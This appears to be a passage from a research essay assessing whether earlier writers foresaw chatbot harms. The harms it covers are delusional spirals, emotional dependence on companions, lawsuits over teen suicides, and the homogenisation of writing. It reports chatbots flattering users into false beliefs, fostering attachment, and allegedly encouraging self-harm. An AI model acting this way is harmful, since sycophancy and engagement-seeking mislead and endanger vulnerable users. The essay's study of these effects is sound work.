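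Read narrowly, Weizenbaum was describing only false beliefs about the program itself, which are one important ingredient of a spiral. All 19 users in the chat-log study treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. He also saw danger in what the Nabla team regarded as a use in 2020. His warning counts as "listed" because he named a harm and who suffers it, but didn't explain how a conversation would deepen a false belief about anything except the program. His phrase "quite normal people" also doesn't describe most people in the recorded severe cases, who were already ill or at risk.

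### A psychiatrist's warning in 2023

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard made a much more specific prediction in an August 2023 editorial, suggesting that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that the exchanges feel so realistic that users easily get the impression they are talking to a real person, while the program's hidden workings leave plenty of room for paranoid speculation. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, judged that Østergaard appeared to have been right.

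The editorial would count as "explained" if it had appeared before the cutoff, because it gives a mechanism and identifies the likely victims. The mechanism explains paranoia about the machine better than it explains the case of Brooks, who was persuaded by praise and invented results. Østergaard is careful about what later cases prove. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he said he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his personal opinion was uninteresting until somebody had tested it.

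He had formed his suspicion by trying ChatGPT, which wasn't available in 2021. A comment on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the first GPT-3 models trained on human feedback hadn't learned to carry on a conversation. That is a fair excuse for missing the way praise accumulates over weeks, but a weaker one for missing the harm altogether, because Replika's users were already telling one another that their AI companions could suffer.

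### Grading the three communities

By the end of 2021 writers had described most of the parts of a delusional spiral, but they had applied them to other problems.

| Part of the mechanism | Who had described it | What they applied it to |
|---|---|---|
| Training on approval teaches a system to please | Amodei and colleagues, Cotra, Barnes | Cleaning robots, bad investments, political opinions |
| A chatbot agrees with whatever the user brings up | Dinan and colleagues, then Weidinger and colleagues | Offensive remarks and stereotypes |
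| Readers sense a mind behind fluent text | Weizenbaum, Bender and colleagues | Attachment to ELIZA, extremist propaganda |
| A long dialogue builds trust | Brundage and colleagues | Fraud |
| A model keeps playing its part | Summers-Stay, quoted by Marcus and Davis | Unreliable medical advice |
| The chatbot's own praise becomes material for its next reply | None of these writers | Nothing |

If each community gets the grade of its best text, the AI-risk community (for Barnes's post and Kokotajlo's story) and the ethics community (for DeepMind's survey) both get "listed". Counting Weizenbaum as a forerunner of the ethics community would not raise its grade. The sceptics get "absent". They had expected dangerous answers, and Brooks's chatbot gave plenty, but they didn't consider why someone would go on believing such answers for three weeks.

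Barnes has the best claim to a higher grade, but the cults in her scenario mostly form around AI characters that somebody has tuned to attract followers, whereas nobody at OpenAI wanted Brooks to write to the National Security Agency.

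## Did anyone foresee emotional dependence?

Someone can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without believing anything false about it. They may know that it is a program and still turn to it every evening instead of ringing a friend. Their messages may look normal, so researchers can't find such people by searching chat logs for delusions and mostly have to ask users about their dependence.

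### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

A person is dependent on a chatbot only if they find it hard to cut down and the habit harms the rest of their life. Attachment or heavy use alone is not enough. A widower who enjoys ten minutes a day with a chatbot, and would be sorry to lose it, is attached to it. A programmer who uses one all day is a heavy user, but she may not care if her employer replaces it tomorrow.

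Most of the measures come from two large trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025).

| Concept | How researchers measure it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Users rate how sad they felt when conversations ended (Kirk and colleagues) | Whether the bond does any harm |
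| Heavy use | Minutes of conversation a day (Fang and colleagues) | Whether the user is working or looking for company |
| Emotional dependence | A scale from 1 to 5 for distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot (Fang and colleagues) | Whether the rest of the user's life suffers |
| Problematic use | A scale for compulsive use with bad consequences (Fang and colleagues) | Consequences the user hasn't noticed |

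Someone who is dependent in the full sense should score high on both of the last two.

### The trial by OpenAI and MIT

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything the participant liked).

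Participants talked for 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user talked for almost 28. Those who talked longer were lonelier at the end of the month (regression coefficient for daily time 0.03), socialised less with other people (−0.05) and scored higher on dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end much better than daily time did, with a coefficient of 0.88.

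The results for daily time are only correlations, because participants chose how long to talk. Long conversations may make people lonely, or people may talk longer because they are already lonely. Average loneliness fell slightly during the month, but every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the change. The 61% who dropped out may also have differed from those who stayed.

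The researchers did randomise the voice. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than those using text. But the engaging voice also kept people talking longer, for 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If longer conversations cause dependence, comparing people who talked for equal times leaves out the main way an engaging voice could do harm.

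Unexpectedly, personal conversations were associated with slightly lower dependence than open-ended ones, while impersonal conversations were associated with higher dependence among heavy users. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot more for decisions and practical problems than for comfort.

### What heavy users talk about

In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations, without anyone reading them. They focused on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, meaning those who had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

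Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs, which included seeking support and expressing affection. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few users they appeared in more than half of their conversations. A company that studies its average user will therefore miss the people most at risk. The researchers couldn't use the classifiers to find out why those people behave as they do, because they knew nothing about the users' lives outside ChatGPT.

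The team also received 4,076 replies to a survey in November 2024. Heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when the chatbot's voice or personality changed. Nine months later OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main model, and the chatbot's personality changed with it.

### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users had been talking to GPT-4o for over a year. Users protested on Reddit and X, some under the slogan "keep4o". Some missed a tool that suited their work, while others wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology.

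OpenAI could have learned from a smaller case. In February 2023 the makers of the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play, and users grieved publicly for partners whose personalities seemed to have changed overnight.

The protest is good evidence of attachment but weak evidence of dependence, since people also complain when a television channel cancels a series they love. The protesters were also a minority of users. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

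### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

A conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for a while. In one of the experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people rated their loneliness before and after 15 minutes of an assigned activity. Ratings fell by about 7 points out of 100 among those who talked to a chatbot, and by about the same among those who talked to a stranger. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. In a second experiment, the relief recurred over a week of daily conversations. But both experiments measured loneliness immediately after the conversation, so they don't show how long the relief lasted.

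Longer trials have found less benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either talk to Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. Within the Replika group, people who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships.

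Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warmer chatbot creates more attachment. A language model represents the text it is working on as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a direction in those numbers, *v*, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming feelings or confiding in the user. They added a multiple of it, λ*v*, while the model was writing. The model showed this behaviour most strongly when λ was 1, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1.

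In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Users of the warm versions felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended than users of the cold ones, and this difference grew. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to a cold version.

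Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth (λ = 0.5), since too much warmth put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as one with λ = 0.3. Developers who train a model on ratings of single conversations are likely to make it warm, because people like warmth most at the beginning.

Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the model less but miss it more, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign that dependence is forming. I read that figure cautiously. Warm versions of the model raised the share of people showing this pattern by about four percentage points, so most of the 23% would probably have shown it with a cold model too. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

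In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for harm by blocking 625 regular ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group, and in-person socialising rose by 0.18. Both effects are small, and broader wellbeing did not change during the two weeks. The participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings, which may have influenced the results.

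Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, not for companionship. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. A chatbot that answers a question about tax or a recipe may therefore remove a small reason to talk to someone. This is not dependence, because the participants managed to stop. But they had all agreed in advance to give up AI in exchange for $40 a week, and a dependent user might well have refused.

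### Companions and friends

In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It had 15,925 participants, according to *Исследование* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Век. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person.

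Since 33% of respondents were companion users and only about 7% lacked such a friendship, at least 26% of respondents, or nearly four in five companion users, must have had one. This doesn't fit the stereotype in Kokotajlo's story of a man whose only friend is a chatbot. People with a good friend can still be lonely, and those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, but the survey can't show which came first.

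The trials and the survey suggest that attachment is common, that its average effect on wellbeing is small, and that serious dependence affects a minority of unknown size. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment, but this doesn't establish the size of that minority because it counts signs of attachment in conversations rather than harm.

### The lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy

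The most serious claims about dependence come from families who have sued chatbot companies. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he had withdrawn from ordinary life as he became absorbed in a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle her case and several others, though settling does not establish that the allegations were true.

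Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him away from his family and encouraged his plans. OpenAI denied responsibility that November and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Several more families sued OpenAI the same month.

If the allegations are true, these teenagers were dependent on chatbots in the full sense of the word. A teenager already in despair may also confide in a chatbot more and more, in which case the long conversations are partly a symptom of that despair. Even if a lawsuit establishes what a company did in one case, it can't show how common such cases are.

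Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, so the bankruptcy does not show that its product failed. In December the company announced a buyer for its platform, with a bid it valued at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal included 21 million user accounts. The company still faced official investigations and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

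The sale also raised a privacy problem. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, objected that users' private conversations were among the assets for sale. When two consumer groups tested the service earlier, a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that whatever the user shared "stays just between you and me". DeepMind's survey had warned of this danger in 2021.

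### Robots that ask for nothing

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, described in her 2011 book *Alone Together* how people come to prefer a machine's company. She had spent years watching children and old people with robotic toys and pets. One 72-year-old woman, unhappy about a break with her son, stroked a robotic seal and comforted it as if it were sad too.

Turkle argued that such a machine offers company without the demands of friendship, such as driving someone to the hospital or putting up with a bad mood. In her account, people first accept it as better than nothing, because nobody else is available. Then they get used to undemanding company, and other people begin to seem like hard work. She named the old, the lonely and children as most at risk. The book counts as "explained", although it is about robots and phones, not language models.

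The computer scientist Matthias Scheutz made a similar argument about one-sided emotional bonds in a chapter of *Robot Ethics*, published at about the same time. He pointed out that owners grew fond even of robotic vacuum cleaners, which nobody had designed to be lovable and which couldn't feel anything in return. He also saw that a company could profit from this attachment, for instance by having a robot persuade its owner to buy things. This too counts as "explained". Ten years later, Barnes included the same profit motive in her scenario about companion bots.

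### A chatbot designed for long relationships

By then Microsoft had built a chatbot for this purpose, XiaoIce, which it released in China in 2014 with the character of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) wrote that its primary goal was to be a companion with which users form "long-term, emotional connections". They reported over 660 million users.

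Microsoft's team measured success by the average number of turns in a conversation, which reached 23. It took the average over one to six months because a chatbot can lengthen a single conversation with bland questions but will lose its users if it keeps doing so. Kokotajlo later imagined developers who rewarded long conversations, found that the model stalled to prolong them, and gave up the idea. Microsoft had already avoided that problem by rewarding the chatbot for making people want to come back.

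One example in the paper follows a user over about two months. He begins by testing what XiaoIce can do, then talks about comics, then asks what kind of boys girls like. After seven weeks he is talking to it almost every day, and two weeks later it is his first choice when he needs to talk. The researchers present this as a success. Other users had much longer sessions, one of more than 29 hours, and Microsoft limited each session to 30 minutes to protect their health.

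A 2019 revision of the paper clearly warns that XiaoIce's personality is so perfect that no human could match it, so users may form unrealistic expectations and "might become addicted" after talking to it for a very long time. The researchers also discuss a user who harms herself by cutting off everyone except XiaoIce. They propose making her take breaks, reminding users that XiaoIce is a machine, and helping them meet other people.

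This counts as "explained", and it is probably the most useful of these forecasts to a product team because it comes with remedies. But the remedies, such as encouraging users to take breaks or spend evenings with friends, lower the figures the team uses to measure its success.

### What Replika's users had said

Researchers had also begun to study people who used companion apps. In 2020 the psychologist Vivian Ta and colleagues analysed 1,854 reviews of Replika and questionnaires from 66 of its users, and found that many valued it as company and as a safe place to talk. In 2021 Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users about how their relationships with Replika had developed. Many had started out of curiosity and came to confide in it as their trust grew. Both studies reported mainly benefits, so they are good early evidence of attachment but provide little evidence about harm.

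The evidence of harm was public as well, but nobody had yet collected it. In a December 2022 paper, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health that Replika users had written on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. The emotional dependence they found was unlike most addiction to games, because users felt that the chatbot had needs of its own and that they had to look after it. The paper came out too late to count as a forecast, but anyone could have read the posts in 2021, and Barnes drew on similar remarks by Replika users that year.

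### Why the warnings stayed off the lists

Part of the reason is that the 2021 lists covered language models, while this work was about robots and apps. XiaoIce relied heavily on hand-written rules and on choosing replies from a stored collection, so a survey of language models could reasonably omit it. DeepMind's survey also excluded risks tied to specific applications. These distinctions hardly mattered to users looking for company, who don't ask how a program produces its replies.

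The findings also seemed positive. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reported that users said talking to XiaoIce gave them a more positive outlook and a sense of belonging. Someone listing risks looks for complaints, and satisfied users don't make any. The interview studies were small and relied on volunteers who still used the app, so they were unlikely to include anyone who had quit after being badly hurt.

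People who worried about AI companions mostly expected harm from products sold as companions. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of adults had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and far more of them used general assistants such as ChatGPT than apps designed for companionship. A reader of Turkle or the XiaoIce paper in 2021 would have known to watch Replika, but would have had less reason to watch an assistant used for tasks such as writing emails.

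### Grading the three communities

The AI-risk community gets "explained" for Barnes's post, the ethics community gets "listed" for DeepMind's survey, and the sceptics get "absent". We could reasonably count Turkle and Scheutz as part of the ethics community, since both studied the social effects of machines already in use. That would raise its grade to "explained". But they wrote about robots, and the later texts on language models made little use of their argument.

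None of these texts earns "weighted", because nobody estimated how many users would come to harm.

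## Did anyone foresee that writing would become more alike?

Homogenisation is a property of a collection of texts, so a developer who checks a model's answers one at a time won't find it, however many he checks. Researchers can ask people whether they find it hard to stop using a chatbot, but asking a writer whether her essay resembles those of strangers is much less useful, because she hasn't read theirs. Someone who reads only her essay can't tell either.

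### Measuring sameness

Researchers usually measure how alike a set of texts is by scoring the similarity of every pair and averaging the scores. A set of *n* texts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so four essays make six pairs.

Suppose four pupils write about the most important things children learn at school, first alone and then with a chatbot's help. The similarity of two essays is the number of arguments they share divided by the total number of distinct arguments in both.

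| Pupil | Arguments made alone | Mark | Arguments made with a chatbot | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Reading, patience | 6 | Reading, teamwork | 7 |
| Ben | Arithmetic, friendship | 5 | Arithmetic, teamwork | 7 |
| Chloe | History, patience | 6 | History, teamwork | 8 |
| Dev | Cooking, losing gracefully | 4 | Cooking, teamwork | 6 |

In the first set, only Anna and Chloe share an argument. It is one out of three, so their similarity is 0.33. The other five pairs score 0, which makes the average 0.06. In the second set, every pair shares one argument out of three, so the average is 0.33. The chatbot gave every pupil the same good advice, and all four marks went up. But the class now makes five different arguments instead of seven, and nobody mentions patience, friendship or losing gracefully any more.

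Researchers usually compare texts with software instead of counting arguments by hand. The software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. This takes little enough computing to use on millions of texts, but the scores also depend on which software produced the lists and how long the texts are.

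### Why a model pulls writers together

A language model tends to produce probable wording. If asked for a metaphor about time, it will probably compare time to a river, because so many people have. People use clichés too, but they don't all use the same one. Developers can make a model choose improbable words more often, though its text becomes incoherent if they go too far.

Training on human feedback can narrow the range further by turning raters' slight preferences into strong habits, as it does with sycophancy. Padmakumar and He tested the effect of this training on writers in an early experiment, reported in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 essays on ten topics. In each session a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the original GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT,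 a version OpenAI had trained on human feedback. The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they asked for, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text.

The researchers summarised each essay as a list of key points and measured how much the lists overlapped in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only InstructGPT's increase, of about 8%, was statistically significant. The sentences that people wrote themselves stayed as varied, so the increased overlap came from the text InstructGPT added. Human feedback may not explain the whole difference between the two models, because OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on example answers written by people.

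These habits matter because so many people use the same models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that over a billion people use language models, most often for writing, editing and coming up with ideas. A popular model that mentions rivers too often therefore affects millions of texts, far more than a novelist with the same habit.

### Better stories, less variety

An experiment with short stories produced almost the same pattern as the four pupils' essays. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

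Stories by people with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly whether the story could become a publishable book. Writers who had scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories in both AI groups were also more similar to one another. When writers were offered one idea, similarity rose by 10.7% of the range of scores among unaided writers, and with five ideas it rose by 8.9%. People wrote these stories themselves, so a shared starting point was enough to make them more alike. Raters could still find each story more novel because each rater read only six. Doshi and Hauser compared the result to a social dilemma, in which every writer does better by using AI but readers have a narrower choice of stories.

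### Indian writers and American suggestions

An average increase in similarity between two groups of writers may not show whether both groups changed or one moved towards the other. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) examined the direction of the change in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, a festival and a public figure, and then write an email asking their boss for leave. About half of the participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

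The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them. The Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style more than the Americans moved towards theirs, though both shifts were small. A simple program that guessed the writer's country from the text was right 90.6% of the time without AI and 83.5% with it. On the emails alone, which didn't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, its accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%, not far above chance.

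Better grammar among the Indians can't account for the whole change, because errors fell by a similar amount in both groups. The essays also lost detail. An Indian participant writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. One who accepted the model's suggestions wrote of lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any festival. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favourite food, and Christmas for a festival.

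Participants usually ignored these first guesses. Three of 24 Indians writing without AI chose Christmas, as did five of 36 writing with it, which is nearly the same share. The model influenced what people chose to write about much less than how they described it.

### Would a different model help?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that writers can avoid sounding like everyone else by using a less popular chatbot. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests, taken from real conversations, to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the answers one model gave to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models both described a line of phone cases with the phrases "Elevate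 your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This comparison is weak because any two descriptions of a phone case will be more alike than a description of a phone case and a poem about grief, even if two people wrote them independently. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

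The critics also examined the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and seemed to produce only two, a river and a weaver. In the critics' own test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river, and the rest were spread over many other images, including a pickpocket and a glacier. This corrects the claim that there were only two metaphors, but the answers were still very similar. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 subjects the critics tested.

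Neither team asked people to answer the same requests, which would have been the most informative comparison. Other studies have made that comparison for lists of ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets, and the models' ideas were less varied in all five. The gap ranged from small to very large.

### Outside the laboratory

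Words that language models overuse can spread quickly through scientific papers. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues used 15.1 million biomedical abstracts to compare each word's frequency in 2024 with the frequency expected from the earlier trend. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. From the excess of such words, they calculated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts. Nearly all the words that became unusually common in 2024 were matters of style, whereas the pandemic had brought in words for new things, such as "remdesivir".

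In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, two of whom worked on the earlier study, analysed the full text of 1.2 million papers. They estimated that 89% of papers showed signs of a model's help by December 2025, whereas the earlier study gave only a minimum. Neither study measured how similar the papers were to one another, and authors who use the same words can still make different arguments.

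The words in fashion also change. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) shows that in abstracts from the publisher MDPI, "delve" fell from 0.3% in 2024 to 0.1% in 2025, while "enhance" rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. Someone who looked only for "delve" might think the influence of language models was fading.

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from the petition website Change.org. In October 2023 it gave everyone in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australians got it eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025, revised September 2026) uses this delay as a natural experiment, with data from 1.5 million petitions. It compares the change in the three countries with the change in Australia, so anything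 that affected all four countries equally cancels out.

Access to the tool raised the average similarity between petitions by 23%, from 0.240 to 0.296. Their titles used plain verbs such as "stop" and "let" less often, and "implement" and "establish" more often. Independent raters thought these petitions were better written and more persuasive, but the petitions attracted no more signatures or comments. In the story experiment, by contrast, individual writers benefited even though the stories became less varied.

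The 23% may be too high, because the typical petition also became 49% longer and length can distort measures based on embeddings. Fengming Liu, for example, had reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release. He withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), after he used a measure that didn't track length and found no such change in six million comments.

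In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), Liu and Shu demonstrated the fault by cutting the same comments to different lengths. The original study's embedding software scored comments cut to 150 words as more alike than the same comments cut to ten words, and the difference was eight times the supposed effect of ChatGPT. In a sample of 575,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, technical answers seemed to converge after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappeared when Liu and Shu controlled for length.

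Liu and Shu list the petition study among those exposed to this problem, meaning only that length could have affected its result. The story experiment held up fairly well in their checks. The effect appeared with all three kinds of embedding they tried, although with the least reliable one it fell just short of statistical significance after they controlled for length.

The difference between Change.org and Reddit may also be real. Petitioners who used the tool all sent their requests to one model through the same hidden instructions, and more than half of the petitions written with access to the tool appear to have been machine-generated. Reddit users have no such tool built into the site, and those who want to argue with a stranger may prefer to write their own comments.

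### Harm, or a change of style?

Programmers often pick an arbitrary number, called a seed, so that a calculation involving chance gives the same result each time it is run. Many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), Burtch examined 61,565 programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and 2026. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs with a seed used 42. Variable names and routine steps had also become more alike, but Burtch found no significant narrowing in the methods used to solve the problems.

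His explanation is that people decide for themselves what they care about and leave the rest to the model. A contestant who tells a chatbot which method to use may not mention the random seed, so the model fills in its usual choice. If this is right, homogenisation should be worst where people have no firm view of what they want to say. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating one another, which gives them a reason to try something different that a pupil with homework due tomorrow lacks.

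Several studies of prose also separate wording from content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, which found that models made the style more uniform while the core content stayed the same. But Padmakumar and He found fewer distinct key points in essays written with InstructGPT. There is good laboratory evidence that ideas can converge, but the evidence that this has happened across society is still weak.

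Uniform wording can even be an advantage. Before 2023, biomedical authors in countries where English is not the main language used the words that models favour, many of them uncommon in everyday English, far less than authors in English-speaking countries did. By 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found little difference in how often the two groups used them. A Korean biologist whose paper no longer shows that she learned English at school has lost some individuality, but reviewers can no longer hold her English against her. Most readers want a methods section to be clear and don't mind if it resembles others.

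The Diwali essays are a stronger case of harm. They were about the writers' own lives, and they lost details that a stranger couldn't have supplied. Admissions essays have a similar purpose, since universities use them partly to tell applicants apart. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme forbade it. The essays had improved since ChatGPT's release, but in 2023 and 2024 each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points. The researchers didn't measure how similar the essays were, and staff may have been penalising applicants for breaking the rule rather than for submitting dull essays.

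So the average similarity of a set of texts can't establish harm by itself. Harm also depends on what the texts are for, and whether the missing variety was useful to readers or important to the writers. The four pupils' teacher might be glad to see teamwork in every essay, but a headmaster collecting ideas for a new timetable would have wanted all seven arguments.

Some of the lost variety can also be recovered. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made models' answers more varied. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes giving AI helpers different characters, so that people start from different suggestions. However, *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier experiments tested only a few fixed arrangements of people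 and models. Their results may not hold for other arrangements. A user who gets a good answer on the first try also has little reason to ask for an unusual one, so variety probably depends on what developers provide by default.

### Three near misses before 2022

Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos had already tested the central mechanism in 2020. For their paper *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, they asked people to write captions for pictures with and without the word suggestions familiar from phone keyboards. With suggestions, the captions were shorter and contained fewer words that the system had not predicted. The researchers concluded that designers should judge such systems by their effect on what people write, as well as by speed and accuracy.

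This is better than most forecasts because it is a measurement. But Arnold and colleagues compared each caption with the machine's predictions, not with other people's captions. Readers had to infer that if millions of phones make similar predictions, their owners will write similar things. The paper also didn't identify anyone whom the change in writing would hurt. On a narrow reading it counts as "listed", although its account of the mechanism would be good enough for "explained".

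In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* showed how an algorithm that helps each firm can harm firms as a group, though it studied hiring rather than writing. It considered firms that choose in turn from the same applicants. If an algorithm ranks applicants more accurately than either of two firms' recruiters, each firm gains by using it. But if both use it, they share its mistakes, and an applicant ranked too low at one firm is ranked too low at the other. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the two firms together can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on their own less accurate recruiters.

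Doshi and Hauser's social dilemma has the same form, with writers in place of firms. Padmakumar and He borrowed the phrase "algorithmic monoculture" for writing in 2023, which shows how easily the idea carries over. But the 2021 paper is about decisions and doesn't discuss people's prose, so its grade for homogenised writing is "absent".

The third text is the Stanford report of August 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues. One of its two main themes was "homogenization", which mostly referred to developers building many different products on a few large models, so that a fault in one model would pass to everything built on it. A biased model might lead several employers to reject the same person. The main argument concerns these shared faults, though readers who see "homogenization" throughout the report may mistake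 it for a prediction about essays. Writing can become more alike even when the shared model has no obvious fault.

Experiments with the models of the time might not have settled the matter. Padmakumar and He found no significant effect with the original GPT-3, so a careful researcher who ran their test in 2021 could reasonably have dismissed the worry. They did find that a model trained on human feedback made people's essays more alike, but OpenAI made such models its default only after the cutoff. Arnold and colleagues found an effect with a much simpler system, possibly because a keyboard offers only the most likely words, while Padmakumar and He had set their models to vary their suggestions.

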